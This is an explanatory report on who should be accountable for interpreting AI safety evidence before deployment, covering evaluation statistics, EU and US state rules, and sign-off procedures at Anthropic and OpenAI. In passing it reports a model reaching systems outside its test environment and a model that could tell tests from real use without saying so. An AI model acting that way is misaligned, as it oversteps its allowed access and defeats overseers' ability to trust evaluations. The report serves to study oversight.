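# Who should be accountable for interpreting safety evidence before an AI model is deployed

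## What safety evidence is and why someone must interpret it

Developers of advanced AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, test a new model for dangerous abilities before deploying it. They check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, whether it could carry out AI research on its own, and whether it might deceive or sabotage the people who run it. Safety evidence is everything the developer knows that bears on these questions: test results, the findings of experts who tried to misuse the model, monitoring logs, incident reports, and the arguments that staff build on them. Someone then has to read the evidence, decide what it means, and decide whether to deploy the model.

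It is not obvious whose job it is to interpret safety evidence. Schuett (2022) noted in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that AI companies are not always clear about whether researchers and engineers, lawyers or the governance team are responsible for risk management.

### From test to decision

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful example to follow through the process. Anthropic has since built stronger models, but it documented this one at length, and an outside group later reviewed part of the reasoning.

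In the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic describes how it assessed the evidence. Three teams (one for biology, one for cybersecurity and a new one called Takeoff Intel) tested several snapshots of the model from different points in its training, including versions without safety training, and wrote up their findings. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the write-up. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out Anthropic's voluntary rulebook on catastrophic risk. Those two decided that the model had not crossed the next capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which the rulebook requires stronger safeguards.

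The evidence they had in front of them was of very different kinds. Most of the examples below come from that system card.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What the reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 45 hard software repairs | Whether the tasks resemble the dangerous work |
| Uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model | 20 molecular biology PhDs writing plans, some with the model and some with only the internet | Whether the participants resemble real attackers |
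| Expert red-teaming | More than a dozen specialists probing for help with a biological weapon | How much weight to give expert impressions |
| Behavioural audits | Automated checks of thousands of transcripts | Whether the model acts the same outside a test |
| Staff experience | A survey of 16 technical employees | Whether staff can estimate such things, and feel free to |
| Outside assessment | A week of red-teaming by a US government centre | How much the outsiders could see |
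| Logs and incidents | A model reaching systems outside its test environment | Whether the event was a fluke |

Outside assessment is growing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company.

Decisions about a model's safety come at several points, not only at launch, and the earliest comes while the model is still in training. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement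 learning run should continue without structured safety documentation.

Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff or systems start using the model. This may happen months before a public release, or without one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks of serious misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

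The model keeps changing after public release. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that better prompts, new tools and new software around a model can raise its abilities significantly with no further training, so an approval from February may cover a noticeably weaker system than the one people are using in June. Conclusions can also change. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After more testing, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that it did.

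The early decisions are becoming more important. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. A developer that assigns someone to read the evidence only before public release leaves the earlier decisions to whoever happens to be running the project.

### Six out of twenty

Suppose a developer gives a model twenty dangerous tasks and it solves six, or 30%. The developer's rules require stronger safeguards for any model that can solve half of such tasks, so this model looks well below the threshold.

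It is less comfortable than it looks. Treat the twenty tasks as a random draw from all the tasks of that kind. The model's true success rate is then uncertain, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for it, a range built to contain the true rate about 95 times in 100:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With an observed rate $\hat p$ of 0.3, $n$ = 20 tasks and $z$ = 1.96, this comes to (0.396 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 15% to 52%, a range that includes the 50% threshold. Sixty successes in 200 tasks would narrow the range to about 24% to 37%, entirely below the threshold. Real results can be closer to the threshold than this one. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 software repairs, and Anthropic had set its threshold at 22.5.

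Adding more tasks would not show whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. A score of 6 out of 20 could come from a model that has an independent 30% chance of success on every try at every task. A user who can try five times would then solve about 83% of the tasks (1 − 0.7⁵). The same score could also come from a model that always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other fourteen, in which case four more tries would add nothing. In a 2024 entry in its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step.

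The software around the model matters just as much. On one task, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard set-up and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and about forty to reach 300-fold. Depending on the software the testers used, the same model therefore did the equivalent of either just under a working day of expert work or well over a working week.

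Test results may also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better, or perform worse, than it would in real use. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes a passage of the system card which says that analysis inside and outside Anthropic suggested Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test is therefore a weak check.

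The twenty tasks may also be the wrong ones. They might all concern designing a weapon, with none on making or delivering one. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran no specific chemical-weapons tests of its own, and it left nuclear and radiological risks to a US government agency that shares only high-level metrics and guidance. There are decent reasons for both choices, such as protecting nuclear secrets, but whoever approves the model ought to know what evidence is missing.

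Even a comparison between models can mislead. Anthropic had experts write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help, then counted the critical failures in the protocols. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model. Groups using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6, and those using the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not mean the newer model is safer. Anthropic cautions that the conditions may explain some of the difference. After consulting experts, it had also lowered the level that would cause alarm from fewer than 4.5 failures to fewer than 1.8. This didn't affect the conclusion here, since 6.6 is above both levels, but such a change could decide the outcome of another test.

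### A threshold that became hard to rule out

In February 2026, a model would cross one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests Anthropic had used to rule this out, so those tests no longer helped. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged in a statement on 10 February that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

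The main support was the survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it could do so already. Anthropic followed up with those five and found that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

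In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later examined how Anthropic had used this survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish that. The most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so sixteen such answers would be compatible with a risk of 1% or of 45%. Anthropic had followed up only with respondents whose answers pointed to more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically, and dangerously, while humans still set the research's direction.

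What tipped METR towards agreement was partly its own testing and partly the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. Nobody had those months of use on the day of the decision. The people who approved the release had to reach a conclusion on thinner evidence than the people who later reviewed it, and that will be the normal position of anyone in the job. (Anthropic has since redrawn the threshold. It now asks whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.)

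### Testing, reviewing, answering, deciding

Several people interpreted the evidence on Opus 4.6 in different roles, which discussions of AI safety often conflate. Testers produce the results. Reviewers check the results and the argument, neither of which they produced. The accountable person is the one named individual who must answer for the conclusion, whoever did the work. Somebody also holds the decision right, the formal power to approve, block, delay, stop or overrule.

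The difference between "responsible" and "accountable" matters here, though everyday English treats them as the same word. Many people can share responsibility for the work, but one person should be accountable for the conclusion. In the invented example, the biologist who wrote the twenty tasks is responsible for their quality, and a colleague is responsible for checking the marking. If something has gone wrong a year later, the accountable person should have to explain why six out of twenty was good enough, and "the biology team told me so" should not be a sufficient reply. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility among executives because that tends to dilute it. Campos and colleagues want a named risk owner for each particular risk, which is compatible with Schuett's advice as long as one person is still accountable for the overall conclusion.

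The person accountable for a safety conclusion can also lack power over deployment, or the reverse, and an organisation chart may not show this. A head of safety may have to answer for the conclusion yet be unable to delay a launch, or a chief executive may be able to launch at will and afterwards say the experts were responsible.

Many large companies, especially banks, assign such roles using the three lines model, which Schuett has adapted to AI developers. The first line is the people who build the product and manage the risks it creates, for example a research lead whose team trains the model and fixes the problems that testing finds. The second line supports and challenges the first. A chief risk officer's team might ask why the test has only twenty tasks and refuse to accept the result until there are more. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports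 to the board. An auditor checks whether the risk team questioned the first line's work before approving it.

In a 2015 survey, three quarters of the internal audit professionals who knew the three lines model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Critics also complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", a remark Schuett quotes from Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of the model. The three lines therefore do not replace a single accountable person, but they do give that person somebody whose job is to disagree, and they give the board a source of information other than management.

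### Putting the interpretation in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It writes down the reasoning that a set of results leaves to the reader. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument must be defensible and that it concerns a given context, so a case for letting fifty employees use a model does not justify releasing it to the public. For the invented model, the case might be that release will not noticeably raise the danger because the model lacks the ability, safeguards block most misuse, and monitoring will catch much of the rest. The score of six out of twenty supports only the claim about ability, and writing out the argument lets a reader see how much of it depends on that score.

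The practice of writing safety cases comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to adopt it. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling safety cases an aspiration it was building towards, and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Anthropic did something similar for Opus 4.6. To avoid relying wholly on the subjective judgement about its research threshold, it wrote a separate report arguing that the risk of sabotage by the model was "very low but not negligible". Such an argument is more useful than a verdict alone because critics can challenge each step. But the company making the argument wants to release the model, and someone still has to decide whether to believe it.

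Making someone accountable for interpreting safety evidence requires deciding who that should be, how much time they get, what they may look at, whether their objection delays deployment or is only recorded, and who checks afterwards that they did the job. Anthropic's staff had so little time that they used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests that were measuring it, and Anthropic itself flagged the danger in that. Access matters too, since METR learned about the unanswered survey question only because Anthropic shared material beyond the published documents.

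## What the law requires a developer to assign

By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had adopted rules on how developers of the most capable AI models must manage catastrophic risk. The rules require a developer to assess the risk and have some internal arrangement for acting on the assessment, but largely let the developer choose who reads the evidence and who makes the decision.

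### The European Code of Practice

The most detailed text comes from the EU, whose AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models on the market. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it.

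The Code is voluntary in that a developer may show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's obligations are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them, for example by requesting information, seeking access to a model or having it recalled. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's objectives, which are set out in the Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A developer that has signed the Code should therefore treat the duties below as its route to compliance, while one that hasn't must persuade the Commission's AI Office in another way.

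Under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Because the rule includes development, it covers early decisions that a launch review would miss. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment.

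The company sets its own standard for "acceptable", but within limits. Under Measure 4.1 it must normally define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. In the example of the invented model that solved six of twenty dangerous tasks (30%) against a threshold of 50%, a signatory would have to explain why a margin of 20 percentage points is large enough when the uncertainty interval runs up to 52%.

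Measure 4.2 applies to the company as a whole and does not specify who makes this determination. The reporting duties come closest to doing so. Before releasing a model, the company must write a report for the AI Office that justifies its conclusion, lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how it decided to proceed. Its general safety framework must also describe how it allocates responsibility. That framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures, so the company also chooses who approves it.

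### Four functions, and a missing one

Commitment 8 requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". It divides the work into four functions and suggests who should hold each one.

| Function | Work | Suggested holder | Version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | One board member may take primary responsibility |
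| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, with narrower duties for the managers below them | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the process, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | At least one executive, with no stated bar on running research or product |
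| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the arrangements itself |

This is close to the three lines model, with a board committee on top. A signatory that adopts all four suggestions, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. A signatory may also allocate the work differently to suit its structure.

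The firmest rule in the table is that the monitoring executive cannot run research or product. This keeps at least one senior person's job separate from the success of the launch. Commitment 8 does not, however, give that executive the power to delay a release. The risk owner is, by design, someone who runs the business that creates the risk. There is a good argument for this, since people who run research can change how a model is trained and a risk officer usually can't. But the person with the most control over the risk then also has a strong reason to want the model released.

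Ownership under the Code also does not require one accountable person. The text refers to suitable "members" of management and allows them to divide the work by research area or product, so one executive could own the risks of a coding product and another those of a biology research programme. Yet Measure 4.1 requires the company to judge whether the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately, and none of the four functions clearly includes making that overall judgement.

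Measure 8.2 is more useful to whoever gets the job, because it requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power to everyone with an assigned responsibility. These resources must be appropriate to the risks, but the measure doesn't specify amounts, though other parts of the chapter contain figures on evaluation time and rules on evaluators' access. A risk officer needs computing power because results depend so much on the software around a model, and without the means to rerun a test, the officer has to take the testers' figure on trust.

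The Code also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include staff being free to challenge decisions about risk and anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. That would be difficult for a company that cannot reconstruct who approved a model and why.

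### California enforces the developer's own promises

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

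Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, which are listed in the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Two of them concern assigning responsibility. The framework must describe how the company approaches reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law does not name a safety officer or require a committee or an executive's signature.

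The duty to follow the framework gives it some force. If a developer's published framework requires its head of safety to approve every release, and the developer releases a model without that approval, it has broken the law, even though it chose the rule itself. California's attorney general can then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

One drawback is that a developer that promises a specific approval by a specific officer has more ways to breach its framework than one that promises "appropriate senior review". A developer can also drop the promise later without anyone's permission, although it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

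The ban on false statements may matter more for interpreting evidence. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead about whether it follows its framework. It can't avoid the subject, because it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new model.

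The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief is not enough. If the developer of the invented model announced that it was "well below" the threshold and the claim turned out to be false, the wide uncertainty interval would make that wording hard to defend as reasonable. It would help to have a written record of how the company weighed the evidence and the name of the person who weighed it, though the penalty falls on the company, not on that person.

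SB 53's whistleblower rules require large developers to give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers or breaches of the law. The company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. A board therefore can't easily claim that it never heard about a problem staff reported this way, but the law does not require the board to do anything in particular about it.

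### New York adds a contact and Illinois an auditor

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

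The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on internal governance practices and its ban on false statements, with the same exception. It is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. As in California, a developer that fails to follow its framework is liable to a penalty.

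New York requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement naming a first, second and third point of contact, but the contact is responsible for receiving inquiries from government and could do that without ever seeing a test result. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may add reporting requirements. It could conceivably ask developers to disclose who approved a model, though the Act doesn't require it to.

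Illinois has gone further towards checking whether the responsible people have any power. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, made it the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including "its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes this to mean implementation of the developer's safety framework.

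An auditor who takes the word "empowerment" seriously would have to check whether the head of safety can get information, obtain staff and delay a launch, as well as whether the job exists. But DLA Piper also notes that the Act does not define "internal controls", so a less thorough auditor might accept an organisation chart as evidence. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, finds no equivalent to the audit duty in California or New York law. It also reports that Illinois penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

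### A federal bill in which outsiders sign

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would extend much of this approach to the whole country. The bill includes a clause on internal governance practices much like the states' own, an annual audit that covers the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and three named points of contact. It would not require a developer to name a safety officer or to have an executive certify that a model is safe.

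The bill does require signed certifications, but from people outside the company. The lead auditor would sign the annual audit. Developers with revenues above $5 billion that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. At least every six months, that organisation's lead assessor would certify that its report on the developer was accurate and that the organisation had no conflicts of interest. The developer would then have 14 days to describe in writing what it was doing about any recommendations. The bill does not specify who in the company writes or signs that reply.

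Under the bill, an outside assessor would sign a judgement about the developer's safety arrangements, but the executive who decided to release the model would not have to sign anything. The assessor's organisation would bear little legal risk, since the bill makes it immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The bill's general ban on false statements is also narrower than California's. It covers only the report that accompanies a model, and only statements the developer knows are false. The largest developers would also face penalties for any material misrepresentation or omission, knowing or not, in the report they must send the government after each outside assessment.

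The FRONTIER Act is still early in the legislative process. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees, according to *US HB9925* (2026) on the legislative tracker LegiScan. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the Act passed, it could displace the state rules. Its clause overriding state law is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

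### What remains the company's choice

The texts require a developer to assign responsibilities, or at least to have governance practices, and let the company choose who is responsible. Company law gives directors general duties, but those duties don't specify who must interpret a test result either.

On a plain reading, a large developer could comply with the law under the following arrangement. The heads of research and product each own part of the risk and approve releases together. A chief risk officer assesses the model and gives an opinion, but cannot delay a release. A board committee oversees the process, and a head of internal audit reports to it. The company publishes the arrangement and follows it. In 2028, an Illinois auditor might criticise the risk officer's weak position, but until then the company could keep a system in which only the people launching the model can stop it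 and no single person is accountable for the overall conclusion about risk.

| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Role required | Person named? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary; AI Act enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, assurance | No, only suggested job titles | None of its own; enforcement under the AI Act can include recall |
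| California SB 53 | In force | Governance practices of the developer's own design | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus three contacts | Contacts only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Senior personnel, whose designation and power an auditor assesses | Left to the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
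| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Governance practices, audited senior personnel, three contacts | Contacts only; outside assessors sign | Generally up to $1 million per violation per day |

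## Who signs off at the leading developers today

The law leaves most of the choice to developers, so the rules on who signs off are in documents the companies wrote. At Anthropic, two people decide, and the board and a body of trustees are usually told afterwards. At OpenAI, management decides on releases with advice from a committee, and guidelines from September 2026 also give three senior leaders a veto over training runs. It is much easier to find out what the companies have promised in these documents than who made a particular decision.

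### Anthropic's two signatures

The Risk Report is the central document in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. In each one, it must describe the threats, evidence and safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

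Suppose the hypothetical model that solved six of twenty dangerous tasks belonged to Anthropic. The company's specialists would assess the risk and draft the report. Anthropic would then ask other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and would usually consult trusted outsiders too. The drafters could use these comments to improve the report, but the decision-makers would also receive the comments themselves. They would therefore see a colleague's objection that twenty tasks are too few, even if the drafters disagreed with it.

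The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or development. Both must approve, so each seems to have a veto, though the procedure has no explicit rule for a disagreement between them. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body of trustees with oversight powers. The board and the Trust therefore ordinarily learn of a decision after it has been made.

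Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, so a model may launch between two reports. If that model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis at release. But the steps above apply to Risk Reports, and the policy does not set out equivalent steps for the separate analysis. That leaves only the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions.

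The same gap affects internal deployment. If staff start using a powerful new model between two reports, the company must discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This check is useful but may come months after staff started using the model. Someone judging Anthropic's arrangement should therefore ask for the record of the individual decision as well as the latest Risk Report.

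The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is the best public evidence that the two officers do sign off. But it records a decision made under a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026, so it does not show how well the newer procedure works.

### When the board and the Trust must approve

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's own models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

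This argument needs special care. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one withdraws its model, an attacker still has four to choose from and needs only one. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, even though the five together create all of it. The argument also becomes easier to make as more rivals catch up, which is when the total danger may be growing.

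Anthropic has a serious reason for allowing the argument. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever rivals did. I don't expect a company under commercial pressure to judge fairly whether that reasoning applies to its own launch, so it makes sense to bring in people further from the product.

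If Anthropic relies on marginal risk in a report and judges that the industry's overall risk is high, it must also use the report to compare its models' abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The weak point is that the policy does not specifically assign anyone to decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role or only a supporting one. It does make the RSO responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means, so the RSO may decide whether a case needs approval from above. The board and the Trust will see the report afterwards and can object that the case should have come to them first.

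In April 2026, Anthropic also authorised the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report, gave it approval over the choice of external reviewers and promised it regular briefings. External review is compulsory if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that such information is missing, so management cannot avoid a review just by disagreeing.

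The Trust has less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Under the policy, the trustees therefore cannot block an amendment that would remove their right to approve or reject reports that rest on marginal risk.

### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

The policy describes the RSO as a designated member of staff who is responsible for carrying it out. It lists six duties:

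1. proposing updates to the policy as needed;
2. approving relevant decisions about developing or deploying models, based on the risk assessments;
3. checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
5. receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
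6. making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The RSO's powers are close to what a single accountable person needs. The RSO can refuse a deployment, has a say over resources and can catch a sales contract that promises a customer something the safety rules forbid. An officer who could only refuse deployments would be much weaker, because a team short of staff or computing power can produce a poor assessment that nobody has grounds to reject.

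Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets the rules in the company's safety policy, makes decisions under them and hears complaints about those decisions. Anthropic has partly dealt with this overlap of roles. Staff can report a possible breach to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, substantiated or not. About once a year, an outside firm must also review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers only compliance with procedure, so the firm could confirm that the RSO approved a report on time and in the right order without assessing whether the approval was wise.

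*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an announcement from October 2024, named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, to the post. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. The July 2026 policy does not name the current holder. Both men also held a senior scientific or technical job, which brings expertise and authority but also closeness to the people who build the models.

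There is a little evidence of how the company behaves when it misses its own requirements. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish a sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, and changed the text on the buffer because its methods could not produce confident predictions of that kind. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and its reasons for the changes are plausible. Still, it responded to missing two requirements by making both easier to meet, and the two people who propose such changes are also the ones who approve models.

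GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomed the Risk Reports for improving transparency in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice.

### OpenAI's committee, management and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a limited number of abilities that could create new risks of severe harm, and the company tests for them during development and before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk.

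The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, is above them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserve the committee's authority over safety. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the nonprofit kept total control only over this narrow set of decisions, and doubts that the nonprofit is exercising enough oversight.

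So the SAG cannot approve or block a release. The SSC can block one, but not every release needs its approval. If the SAG advised against releasing the hypothetical model, management could still release it unless the SSC intervened. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the officer responsible for the safety rules shares the release decision.

In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The framework describes in more detail how OpenAI would interpret a score like six out of twenty. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also considers expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and the quality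 of the tests, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That precedent would be a good argument for stronger safeguards on the invented model, whose uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

Somebody then has to write down why the risk is acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, drawing on the SAG's recommendations and, where appropriate, outside experts. The framework does not name who makes the holistic judgement or who gives the approval. Its chapter on responsibility names two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator needs to know which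 company to fine, but only a person can explain why six out of twenty was good enough. The document is only a public summary of OpenAI's EU framework, so the full version may be more specific.

OpenAI's new May framework refers readers to an appendix of the older *Preparedness Framework* for more on who governs a deployment. OpenAI has designated the May framework as the one that SB 53 obliges it to follow, but it is unclear whether the cross-reference makes the appendix enforceable too. Anthropic likewise handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The best-known account of who signs off at a company may therefore not be the one that the law obliges it to follow.

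### The people behind OpenAI's job titles

The May framework lists who may propose changes to it, including the SAG, the head of safety systems and the head of Preparedness, whose team assessed catastrophic risks. Within months, both heads had left those jobs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the departures of several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness, had moved to work on AI that improves itself.

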